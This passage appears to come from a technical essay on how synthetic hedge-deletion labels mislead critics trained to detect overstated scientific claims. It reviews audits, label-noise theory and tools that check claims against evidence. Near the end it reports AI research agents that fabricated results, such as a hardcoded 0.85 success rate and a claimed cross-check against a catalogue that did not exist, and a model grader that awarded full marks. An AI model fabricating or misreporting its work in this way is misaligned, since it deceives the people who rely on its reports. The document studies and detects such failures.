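Not every edit leaves such a clue. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes tests on scientific fact-checking data in which classifiers saw only the claims. A classifier trained on claims that people had negated scored well above chance. One trained on claims that a program had falsified by swapping medical terms scored little better than chance, though this could partly be because the generated claims differ in style from the test claims. A false claim with a swapped term looks much like a true one. Removing a hedge does leave a clue, because it changes the feature that separates the two labels.

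On ForceBench, a test by Wang and colleagues, a simple program that compares the words of a claim with those of the cited passage did about as well as four large language models. The program lowers a claim's score if, for example, "may" has become "will" or a range has become a single figure. It failed to rank the warranted claim above the stronger one in 23 percent of 198 pairs. The language models, told explicitly to judge whether the passage warranted the claim's strength, failed 24.5 percent of the time on average. The researchers had tailored the program to the kinds of edit in the test, so it isn't a better judge in general. It also wasn't tested on any cases in which the bolder claim was warranted, because ForceBench contains none.

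### Why more data does not correct the errors

A model can often learn well from data with some wrong labels, depending on how the errors are distributed. The simplest type of label error in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) is *random classification noise*, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose that chance is 15 percent, and the training set contains 100 cases in which strong trials support the claim "The drug reduces migraine days." About 85 of those cases will have the right label, and the model can learn from that majority.

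The recipe's errors are systematic. If all 100 sentences come from the editing step, the recipe wrongly labels all 100 "overstated". Collecting 10,000 more would make the critic more confident in the mistake.

Theories that let the error rate vary from one example to another usually rule this out by assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a standard version of the condition. For every input *x*,

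ρ₋(*x*) + ρ₊(*x*) < 1.

If "overstated" is the positive class, ρ₋ is the chance that an acceptable claim is labelled "overstated", and ρ₊ is the chance that an overstated claim is labelled acceptable. The condition requires the label to be informative about the truth for every input, not just on average. When a strengthened claim has sufficient evidence, the recipe always labels it wrongly, so ρ₋(*x*) = 1. This violates the condition, so a method whose guarantee depends on it has no guarantee here.

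The problem is less extreme when some of the original sentences have no hedges. Some authors will have written "The drug reduces migraine days" themselves, based on equally strong trials, and the recipe labels those sentences "acceptable". The critic is then trained on the same input with both labels. What it learns depends on how many copies came from authors and how many from the editing model, a ratio unrelated to the evidence.

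A hedge detector would flag plain statements of well-established results and pass hedged claims that have almost no evidence. A writer could avoid most flags by adding "may". General-purpose models already show some preference for hedged text. Liao and colleagues had two AI reviewers score rewritten paragraphs before and after another model removed qualifications that the source material did not support. Removing them lowered the overall score by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, although both annotators had judged 36 of the 60 qualifications they checked to be redundant. Part of the drop may be due to content lost in the trimming. Training a reviewer on edit-based labels would probably strengthen the preference.

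### Edits that do more than strengthen

The argument for three states depends on the edit making the claim stronger in at least one respect and weaker in none. Edits by language models, or by programs that delete words that appear on a list, do not always meet this condition.

An edit can change what the claim is about. Suppose a model turns "The drug probably reduces migraine days" into "The drug reduces migraine pain". If the trials measured pain carefully but hardly counted days, the edited claim may be warranted while the original is overstated. This is the combination that a pure strengthening rules out, and both of the recipe's labels are wrong. If a share *d* of all pairs is like this, the share of wrong labels rises to

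(*a* + *c* + 2*d*) / 2.

To keep such pairs out of ForceBench, the annotators rejected any edit that changed the main subject or event, or that added an unrelated claim.

Some statements of doubt are claims about the evidence, so removing them can also change the subject. In one of the papers that Liao and colleagues used, readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more. GPT-6-astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". This sentence denies that certain evidence is sufficient, which is a different claim from the paper's finding and not a weaker version of it. The paper's own results can show that the denial is misplaced. A model that strengthened the sentence back to the original finding would replace an unsupported claim with a supported one.

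Hedges that contain a negation cause more trouble, because removing them can reverse the claim. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) includes a long list of hedges for analysing peer reviews, including "unlikely", "cannot" and "unclear". A program that removed every word on such a list could turn "The drug is unlikely to damage the liver" into "The drug damages the liver", whereas the stronger version would be "The drug does not damage the liver". If trials have found liver damage, the reversed claim is warranted and the original is not, so again both labels are wrong.

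Deleting a hedge can weaken a claim. "It is false that the drug may damage the liver" rules out the possibility of damage, but without "may" the sentence rules out only the damage itself. Deleting a booster can strengthen a claim, as when "clearly" is removed from "The trial did not clearly show a benefit". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) partly handles this by not counting hedges and boosters that come within three words after "not", "never" or a similar word. That rule covers "not clearly" but does not handle "unlikely", which contains its own negation.

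Deleting a hedge sometimes barely changes a claim, because another hedge still expresses the same uncertainty. For example, "The drug may possibly reduce migraine days" is hardly any weaker than "The drug may reduce migraine days". Either both versions are warranted or both are overstated, so one label must be wrong when the recipe gives them opposite labels.

Finally, an edit can strengthen one dimension of a claim and weaken another, as when a model deletes "probably" but narrows "adults" to "adults over 60". If the trials enrolled only people over 60, the edited claim may be warranted even though the original was too broad. Belem and colleagues give a real example from a model's rewrite of a scientific finding. The original researchers had reported that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first convincing demonstration of a professional group being more accurate at matching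 faces. The rewrite credited the profession with "unparalleled precision" but dropped the claim to be first. This made it stronger about the group's skill but weaker about the study's novelty, so neither version is stronger overall.

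## How often are the automatic labels wrong?

No published study appears to measure how many strengthened claims remain warranted. Measuring this directly would require editing each claim in a random sample and having judges compare both versions with the evidence. The only evidence on this question is indirect. A test set built for another purpose gives a rough limit on *a*, the share of pairs in which both claims are warranted. Audits of scientific writing are relevant to *c*, the share in which both are overstated, but most of them compare one wording with another without checking either against the evidence.

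### Strengthened claims that stay within the evidence

ForceBench comes closest to measuring *a*. Its annotators examined 433 candidate pairs, each with a cautious claim and a stronger version of it, and rejected 150 of them (35 percent). They rejected only some of these because the passage already supported the stronger claim. Wang and colleagues do not say how many, so 35 percent is only an upper limit on *a* for that pool.

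The recipe's own pairs could exceed that ceiling. Wang and colleagues looked for passages with a visible limit, such as a "may", a date or a range, and wrote the cautious claim to fit it, so they were aiming for pairs in which only the cautious claim is warranted. The recipe takes whatever authors wrote. The annotators also had to judge each claim by one passage, ignoring everything else they knew. A passage that says a drug "may" help does not support "helps", even if ten good trials elsewhere do. More of the stronger claims would be warranted if they were judged against all the published evidence.

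The wording of randomised trials also suggests that *a* is not negligible. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,275 studies from 18 leading journals, including 105 randomised trials. Such trials are the standard way to show that a treatment causes an effect, so Haber and colleagues expected bolder wording in them. But the most common word linking treatment and outcome in the trial abstracts was "associate" (16 abstracts), followed by "reduce" (14) and "increase" (11). If an editing model changes "was associated with lower blood pressure" to "lowered blood pressure" in such an abstract, the stronger claim may well be warranted. Haber and colleagues did not check how strong each trial's evidence was, so these counts don't give a rate.

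Authors also differ in how cautious they are, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, used a language model to classify the conclusions of 91,933 abstracts. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people without assigning them to treatments. After adjusting for topic, study design and journal, Wang and Yu found that the odds of a causal claim were about 1.9 times as high for authors in Italy as in the United States. Less experienced authors and smaller teams also made more causal claims. If the evidence is equally good in both countries, some Americans are claiming less than they could, or some Italians are claiming too much. The same strengthening edit can then make one author's sentence a warranted claim and another's an overstated one.

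### Original claims that already go too far

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They rated causal statements on a seven-step scale from no statement, through "associated with" and "might increase", to "increases". They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main statement ranked higher than the paper's. They made similar comparisons for advice to readers and for animal findings presented as findings about people.

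Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the exercise with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. For each comparison, the table shows the share of applicable press releases that went further than the paper.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 51% |
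| Stronger causal claim from correlational data | 33% | 27% |
| Animal or cell study presented as human | 36% | 21% |

Bratton and colleagues think the figure in the last row fell because universities had agreed to mention animal research openly in their publicity. Causal exaggeration may also have fallen. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports rates of 28 percent in 2014 and 13 percent in 2015, after the first study's results became widely known, but notes that the drop could be a natural fluctuation.

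News stories tend to repeat the exaggerations in press releases. In the 2011 sample, 81 percent of stories overstated causality when the press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it had not. A recipe that collects its original claims from the news would label many of these exaggerated claims "acceptable".

All these counts use the paper's own wording as the standard, which is also the recipe's mistake. If a paper overstates its results and the press release repeats the claim, the press release isn't counted as exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues therefore expect their rates to be too low. The method can also overcount, because an accurate press release looks exaggerated next to a paper that hedges too much. In an example from Bratton and colleagues, a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it. The coding scheme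 counts this advice as an exaggeration because it isn't in the paper.

Labels of this kind are already used as data for critics. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned the two collections into 663 pairs of sentences, one from an abstract and one from its press release. They labelled 144 pairs "exaggerates" because the press release made the stronger causal claim, 113 "downplays" because it made the weaker one, and 406 "same". People wrote both sentences, so there is no artificial edit to detect. But calling a pair "exaggerates" still assumes that a claim stronger than the abstract's is stronger than the evidence.

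*Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared wording with evidence in the 50 health studies shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and in 64 news articles about them. Reviewers trained in causal inference first judged how well each study could establish a cause, considering problems such as missing data and *confounding*, in which some third factor explains the link. They then judged whether the causal language was too weak, accurate or too strong. It was too strong in 34 percent of the studies and 48 percent of the news articles.

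If the recipe started from claims like those in the 50 studies, about a third of its "acceptable" labels would be wrong. That is 17 percent of all its labels, even if every strengthened claim was overstated. The rate is probably lower for research in general, because bold claims may be more likely to spread on social media. But the reviewers considered only causality, so they could have missed claims that were overstated in other ways.

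Other audits are larger but count only causal wording:

- **General medicine:** Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *Publication of observational studies making claims of causation over time*, classed 40 of 208 observational studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as making a causal claim, or 19 percent.
- **Observational studies across medicine:** Wang and Yu found causal claims in 31.7 percent of their abstracts.
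- **Longitudinal studies:** Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, reviewed papers from *The BMJ*. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, gives their result as 48 percent consistently causal and another 20 percent inconsistently so.
- **Social work:** The same veterinary study cites a rate of 60 percent among studies whose designs did not justify a firm causal conclusion.

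Most of these figures are poor estimates of *c*. They include some warranted claims, because observational data can sometimes justify a causal claim. They also leave out overstated claims that contain a hedge. For example, Wang and Yu put "may reduce" in the same category as "is associated with", so they would not count a claim that a drug may reduce deaths as causal, however little evidence there was for it.

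Readers also disagree about which sentences are causal. In the 2022 review by Haber and colleagues, 26 of 47 reviewers thought that even "associate" implied some causation. The 1,170 studies that were not randomised trials received the following final ratings.

| Causal implication of the abstract's main finding | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Weak | 34.2% |
| Moderate | 33.2% |
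| Strong | 18.7% |

Nineteen percent of abstracts count as "causal" if only those rated strong are included, and 52 percent if those rated moderate are too. Two reviewers working independently chose the same rating only 35 percent of the time.

An abstract can also pair a cautious finding with a bolder recommendation. About a third of these abstracts recommended an action, and in 44.5 percent of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did. An abstract might say that a food is "associated with" heart disease and then advise people to avoid it. The recipe would label both sentences "acceptable", although the advice makes sense only if the food causes the disease.

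### An audit of AI interpretability papers

Overstated originals also occur outside medicine. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited 186 claims from 50 papers on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. They rated each claim twice on a ladder with three rungs, once for what its method can show and once for what its wording suggests. The lowest rung is for associations, and the middle one is for the effects of an intervention. The top rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, or about the one mechanism responsible.

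For example, researchers can train a simple classifier to read a sentence's sentiment from a language model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about sentiment, a finding on the lowest rung. But papers often report this as "the model encodes sentiment". Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the top rung because readers can take it to mean that the model uses the information in its computation.

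The wording ranked higher than the method for 53.5 percent of the claims (95 percent confidence interval: 44 to 63 percent). The share falls to 47 percent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just be names, don't count as claims of uniqueness. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 percent) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9 percent), so collecting claims from the body of a paper would not have avoided the problem.

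If readers always took the stronger meaning, about half the "acceptable" labels on such claims would be wrong. The real value of *c* is probably lower, since specialists may understand "encodes" to mean only that the information is there. Joshi and colleagues say their figure measures how readers could misinterpret the claims and does not show that the findings are unreliable. A language model did the main annotation, and when seven models classified the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

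Hedges also didn't affect the rungs assigned in the audit, so "may encode" ranked as high as "encodes". Both claims in a pair made by deleting "may" would therefore get the same verdict. The audit's result is better evidence about strong verbs than about certainty edits, which the recipe relies on most.

### Original claims written by language models

If a language model wrote the original text, its claims may have changed in strength before the recipe starts. Belem and colleagues measured how often this happens with five models: GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and rewrote them as if for the *New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients.

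Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its source. The researchers labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B" without indicating which was the original, and the model rated which expressed more certainty on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favoured different texts. The table shows how often certainty rose or fell for the models that changed it least and most.

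| Task | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite a finding as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and Llama, which raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific findings. In the radiology reports, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. When Claude Haiku repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology paraphrases, the share that were more certain than the source rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five.

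Larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of the news rewrites, compared with 75 percent for Haiku, and GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. When the researchers told the five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the average for news rewrites fell from 64 to 42 percent, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. A developer who uses a model to turn passages into short, self-contained claims should therefore expect some changes in strength, even with careful instructions.

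People also find it hard to judge certainty. When 129 annotators judged 240 pairs of texts, their agreement was only about 0.25 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The model judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The overall rates are therefore more trustworthy than the model's verdict on any single pair.

Belem and colleagues measured changes in certainty without looking at the evidence behind the findings, so none of these figures is a rate of overstatement. Claude Haiku stated 49.6 percent of the scientific findings with more certainty when it rewrote them as news. If every source sentence had claimed exactly as much as its evidence supported, all of those rewrites would be overstated. But some would be warranted if the source sentences were more hedged than the evidence required. If a source sentence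 is overstated, a rewrite that lowers its certainty can correct it, and one that leaves its certainty unchanged is overstated too.

### How to measure the rate in a particular dataset

Because the rates vary so much by field and source, developers who use the recipe need to check a sample of their own pairs. Suppose they draw 200 pairs at random and ask annotators to judge both claims in each pair against the evidence, without saying which one a model edited. The annotators find that 40 of the strengthened claims are warranted. The estimate for *a* is then 40/200, or 20 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is

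1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. The true share plausibly lies between 14.5 and 25.5 percent.

The same sample gives an estimate of *c*. If 20 of the original claims are overstated, *c* is 10 percent, plus or minus about 4 points. These shares match those in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, so 15 percent of all labels are again wrong, plus or minus about 3 points. Halving these margins requires four times as many pairs.

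A sample of 200 pairs is too small to compare error rates across the five ways to strengthen a claim. If it contains 40 pairs of each kind, an estimated error rate of 20 percent has a margin of about 12 points either way. To test whether deleting "may" causes more labelling errors than presenting a link as a cause, developers would need a few hundred pairs of each kind.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. This fails if many come from the same paper, since an author who overstates one result may overstate the next. The interpretability audit had between three and four claims per paper. Treating its claims as independent would give a margin of about 7 points, but a calculation that allowed for the grouping gave between 9 and 10. Taking only one claim from each paper avoids this problem.

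Annotators also need a rule for partly supported claims. James and colleagues define a separate category, "partially overstated", for claims with only some components supported by the evidence. One example is "The drug reduces migraine days and improves sleep" when the trials never measured sleep. An audit with only two labels has to count this claim as overstated.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw and leaves out mistakes by the annotators. Suppose they wrongly accept 10 percent of the overstated claims and wrongly reject 10 percent of the warranted ones. The share of strengthened claims they call warranted is then

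0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*).

If that share is 20 percent, *a* is really 12.5 percent. About 17 or 18 of the 40 claims that looked warranted would be mislabelled, and a larger sample would not remove this bias. To correct for it, the developers need to estimate how often their annotators are wrong, for example from a smaller set of claims that experts have checked with particular care.

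## Which evidence should decide the label?

Annotators who check a claim "against the evidence" need to know which evidence counts, because the choice can change whether the claim passes. They could compare the claim with the wording of its source, with the evidence in a given passage or document (such as a paper's tables and figures), or with all the available evidence.

Suppose a paper pools six large, consistent trials of the migraine drug. Its tables show a clear benefit, but its author cautiously concludes that the drug "may reduce migraine days". A summary of the paper says "The drug reduces migraine days". Two years later, two much bigger trials find no benefit.

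| Yardstick | What the annotator compares the summary with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Source wording | The sentence "may reduce migraine days" | Overstated |
| Document evidence | The six trials in the paper's tables | Warranted |
| All available evidence, when the summary appeared | The six trials and everything else published by then | Warranted |
| All available evidence, two years later | The same, plus the two bigger trials | Overstated |

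Misreporting a paper and overstating its data are separate faults, and dropping the hedge is only the first. The last row also shows that judging a claim against more evidence is not always more lenient, because new evidence can count against the claim.

Sometimes the claim itself determines which evidence should decide the label. "The author concludes that the drug reduces migraine days" is a claim about the paper, so the paper's wording is the right evidence, and the claim is wrong. But if the claim is "The drug reduces migraine days", which is about the drug, the author's wording shows only how one careful person interpreted the data.

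### The wording of the source

Comparing a claim with its source's wording requires only the two texts. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist that a model judge can use to assess summaries. One question is whether the summary leaves out hedges from the source, "thereby overstating the strength of a conclusion". The migraine summary fails that test regardless of what is in the tables.

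Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, applies the same standard to the memories of AI agents. An agent can't keep every conversation in full, so a model condenses each one into short notes that the agent later acts on. In Kwon's example, a user mentions that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The model stores a note that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026, and the agent then gives Alice access that she never had. Belem and colleagues found that language models change the certainty of a text even when the rewrite is within a word of the original's length, so condensing isn't the only cause.

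FACTWASH is a program that compares each note with the conversation before the agent stores it. It matches every sentence in the note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then runs seven checks. Five look for a missing hedge, speaker, condition or date, or for a denial that has become an assertion. The other two look for conclusions and totals that have lost the figures behind them. The program then passes the note, passes it with warnings, asks for a rewrite or rejects it. If no source sentence matches, the program labels the note "uncheckable" and never counts it as a pass. Kwon argues that reporting an unchecked note as verified would repeat the mistake that the program is meant to catch.

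Even this narrow comparison is hard to automate. FACTWASH relies on word lists, and in sentences annotated by other researchers, the lists found 94 percent of the negations but only 66 percent of the hedges and 49 percent of the attributions. Kwon added forty terms to catch unusual hedges and attributions such as "my sense is". This raised the detection rate from 25 to 92 percent on the examples that had prompted the additions, but the rate on new examples was 14 percent.

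Kwon also examined notes that would mislead a later reader, which the paper calls "bad writes". Of 20 bad notes made from conversations with hearsay, 11 (55 percent) had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on scope. Of 29 bad notes made from business emails, only 2 (7 percent) had. The other 27 contained something the model had invented or wrongly inferred. For example, one sender asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report, and the model wrote "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". Both percentages are shares of the bad notes, so they do not measure how often the model writes a bad note.

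The samples are small, and Kwon was the only person labelling them. On a second blind pass through 40 of the email notes, Kwon gave the same label to 28. The conversations were written to contain hearsay, so 55 percent is an upper bound for that setting. The difference between the two settings is too large for these problems to explain fully, but its exact size is uncertain.

The email results also bear on the synthetic recipe, because a training set that labels every missing hedge "overstated" will include many harmless omissions. Kwon judged only about a third of the flagged notes to be misleading, because the hedges missing from business email were usually attached to claims that nobody disputed. FACTWASH had a similar problem with news summaries, which can reasonably leave out phrases like "according to the AP". It blocked 37.5 percent of the sentences that three annotators had all found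 free of errors.

The label should depend on the source's wording when that wording is the only evidence. The remark about Alice is the agent's only evidence, so the claim in a note shouldn't be stronger than the one in the remark. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an earlier study by Kwon, recommends that the model writing the notes keep the source's tentative phrasing. A research paper is different because its data may support stronger or weaker claims than the ones in its text.

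### The evidence in a document

*RIGOURATE*, by James and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to label claims by the evidence in a document. Eight language models compared 10,641 claims with the evidence in their source papers. Each model scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without peer reviews.

The researchers kept only papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, to reduce the effect of disagreement between reviewers. The eight models voted on which sentences of the abstract and introduction stated the paper's own findings. In a manual check of 200 sentences, the models were right more than 98 percent of the time. The models then searched the body of the paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim, though only five of the eight could read images.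 In a manual check of 100 of the resulting pairs of claims and evidence, over 91 percent were correct.

For this search, the models were instructed to leave out sentences that only paraphrase the claim. Otherwise, a bold claim in a paper's abstract could count as supported because the conclusion repeats it, and the procedure would move back towards comparing one sentence's wording with another's.

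The peer reviews raised scores by only 0.028 on average, and scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79. But 73 percent of the claims that first scored below 0.3 went up, and 79 percent of those that first scored above 0.7 went down. James and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. It could also be regression to the mean, since extreme scores on any noisy measure tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement. The eight models also agreed with each other more closely once they had the reviews, which is a better sign of improved calibration.

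Reviews are also a less clear standard because their scores can reflect knowledge from outside the paper. A reviewer may know that a rival method already does the same thing, or that a dataset is too easy, even though the paper mentions neither.

The researchers then trained one set of models to find evidence and another to predict the scores. Training brought the second set's scores much closer to the panel's averages. The table shows the agreement between each model's scores and those averages, where 1 is perfect.

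| Model | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The best models without training, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, reached 0.49, so a small trained model did better than larger untrained ones. Figures and tables clearly help too. But the targets came from the panel, so these gains show that a model can learn to imitate it. One of the panel's eight members was a larger relative of the Qwen model that did best. Whether the trained model also agrees better with people depends on how good the panel's scores are, and those were tested only against two people's ratings of 30 claims, where agreement was 0.62.

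### The quote attached to a claim

The annotator often sees only the passage the writer cited. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in medicine in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 222 clinical questions to 14 language models, along with sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim in their answers. A model judge then read the question, the claim and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported every part of the claim.

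If they did not, the judge had to decide whether the quote itself made the point in the claim. A claim *inflates* a point if the quote makes it but the claim goes further. For example, the claim may turn "may consider" into "should", extend advice about some patients to all patients, or turn an association into a cause. A claim *adds* a point if the quote does not make it. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quote recommending the aspirin did not include a starting time. Claims that did both counted as inflation.

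Across the 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one accurate quote. Adding up the judge's verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The quotes support the whole claim | 3,902 | 55.4% |
| The claim adds a point | 2,725 | 38.7% |
| The claim inflates a point | 420 | 6.0% |
| The quotes contradict the claim | 2 | under 0.1% |

Of the 420 inflated claims, 293 strengthened a point, 115 widened its scope and 12 presented an association as a cause. The share of inflated claims ranged from 2 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 11 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

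A developer who labelled every claim without full support "overstated" would therefore be labelling mostly additions, which outnumber inflations by more than six to one. Most of those additions had support elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took 2,607 claims that the quotes supported in part and had the judge model search the guideline sections that the writer had read. It found text supporting the whole claim in 2,453 cases, or 94 percent. For Claude Opus 5, the share of claims with full support rose from 37 to 85 percent when the same claims were checked against the sections rather than the quotes alone.

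The main verdicts seem reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand, and their agreement with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they did not check the distinction between adding and inflating. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, found 379 inflated claims, close to the first judge's total, but it attributed fewer of them to strength and more to scope. In the search for missing support, a program confirmed that each passage was in the guideline, but only a model judged whether it supported the claim.

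The wording of a medical guideline is also a good indicator of the evidence. Guideline committees, unlike ordinary authors who might write "may" out of habit, choose between "should" and "may" to express how strong a recommendation is, so replacing one with the other changes the recommendation.

### Code and run logs

A paper's tables are good evidence only if they report what happened. When an AI system runs the experiments, annotators can often check this against the system's code and the log of its actions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a system that reported coding two historical texts "in full" and cross-checking the results against a catalogue of 44 statements from them. The log showed that the system had received only truncated copies of the texts, and its code contained no catalogue. A model grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

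Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated this kind of check. Given a paper and its code, an AI coding agent first lists the paper's numerical results and figures, and treats each as a claim. It then reads the code and any logs, looking for contradictions. If reading does not settle a claim, the agent runs the code. Finally it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

- Verified: the code or its output supports the claim.
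- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from those the paper describes.
- Experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the code produces different numbers.
- No code files: nothing in the files could have produced the result.
- Insufficient evidence: there is some relevant material, but not enough to decide.

In one paper, the success rate was supposedly the share of attempts that reached the goal, but the code set it to 0.85 and added random noise. Another paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file recorded 2.2. Across 144 papers written by AI systems, the agent verified 50.0 percent of 6,978 claims, found 21.2 percent fabricated and could not verify 28.8 percent. Researchers examined 144 of the detected fabrications and confirmed 142. They did not look for fabrications the agent had missed, so the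 true rate could be higher. AI reviewers of the conference papers in the sample raised concerns about only 14 percent of the fabricated claims in those papers.

A log can establish whether a program ran three times, which data it used and what score it printed, but not whether three runs are enough to call a result "consistent", whether the test data resemble real use, or why one method beat another. Chen and colleagues leave out claims that a log can't establish. They instruct the agent to skip phrases like "significant improvement" when no result is given as a number.

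Much overstatement is in those phrases. The object detector described earlier, with its 9.8-fold improvement, would pass a check against the logs, because both scores were real. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that produces research papers automatically, reports the same division among human reviewers who compared papers with code, logs and raw outputs. The reviewers almost always recorded a violation when the code could prove a serious failure, such as a number with no traceable origin, but they usually noted softer problems only as weaknesses. Logs are therefore best for checking the evidence itself, and someone still has to judge how strong a claim that evidence supports.

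### All the available evidence

A patient deciding whether to take the migraine drug cares about everything known about it, not just one paper. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) applies this broader standard by having systems search a body of literature and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. A claim also counts as refuted if a thorough search finds no support for it.

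Counting missing evidence against a claim is reasonable when the search was thorough and researchers would have published the evidence if it existed, but not when the only source is a single passage, which omits nearly everything. The "uncertain" category is also a poor fit for overstatement, because it includes claims that the evidence supports only with meaningful caveats. Many overstated claims are of that kind. For example, "The drug reduces migraine days in adults" needs a caveat if the trials enrolled only women. A critic trained on these labels would withhold a verdict on claims it should flag.

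Using all the evidence also makes labels expensive to produce, and they can become outdated, as the two late trials of the migraine drug show. Another problem arises if the annotators search the whole literature but the critic gets only one passage. Two claims with equally strong wording and equally good passages may then have different labels because of studies the critic never sees, and training cannot teach the critic to tell those claims apart.

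The label should therefore depend on the evidence the critic will have. For a critic that checks summaries or reports against their sources, this is usually the evidence in the source document. Annotators can separately record whether a claim misreports the source's wording, so the migraine summary would get one label for misreporting the author and another for staying within the data. They can also attach a description of the evidence used to each label, so that someone can revise the label if more evidence becomes available.

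### How missing evidence creates wrong labels

Even if everyone agrees to judge a claim by a whole paper, annotators and model judges often see only the parts that a search program selected. Write *E* for the full evidence base and *E′* for the part that the search found. In the notation introduced earlier for licensed claims, a new kind of error occurs when

support(*E′*, *C*) < requirements(*C*) ≤ support(*E*, *C*).

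The claim is warranted, but the annotator sees too little of the evidence and labels it "overstated".

Suppose "The drug reduces migraine days" requires three consistent trials, and the paper describes exactly three. The search has a 90 percent chance of finding each trial, independently. It finds all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the annotator wrongly labels the claim "overstated" about 27 percent of the time. Now suppose any one of the trials is enough for "The drug probably reduces migraine days". The search misses all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the annotator wrongly labels this claim 0.1 percent of the time.

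Missing evidence therefore causes the most labelling errors among strong claims that are warranted. The synthetic recipe mislabels the same claims, so a critic trained on the annotator's labels would again learn to treat bold wording as a sign of overstatement. This can happen even when the annotator carefully compares every claim with the evidence provided.

Conversely, an overstated claim may look warranted if a search finds the trials that favour the drug but misses the one that does not, or misses the paragraph in which the author admits a flaw.

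Searches miss a lot of evidence. In *RIGOURATE*, the best trained search model placed 48 percent of a claim's supporting items among its first 20 results, up from 41 percent before training. The missed items matter less than the percentage suggests, because a typical claim in the test set had about 23 supporting items, many of which probably repeated each other. But the scoring instructions have no option for a claim whose evidence is missing. They also list "lack of experimental details" among the signs of exaggeration, so a claim may get a higher exaggeration score because the search failed to find the details.

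Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how harder searches affect ordinary fact-checking. They gave one model 293 claims, first with small collections that contained only passages chosen by annotators, then with full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model search repeatedly, plan its questions or choose its own tools did not recover the loss. The model was judging truth and falsehood, so the figures do not carry over directly to overstatement. Strength may be even harder to judge from partial evidence, because it may take several studies to support a strong claim, while a single sentence can refute one.

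### Why "cannot tell" should be a separate label

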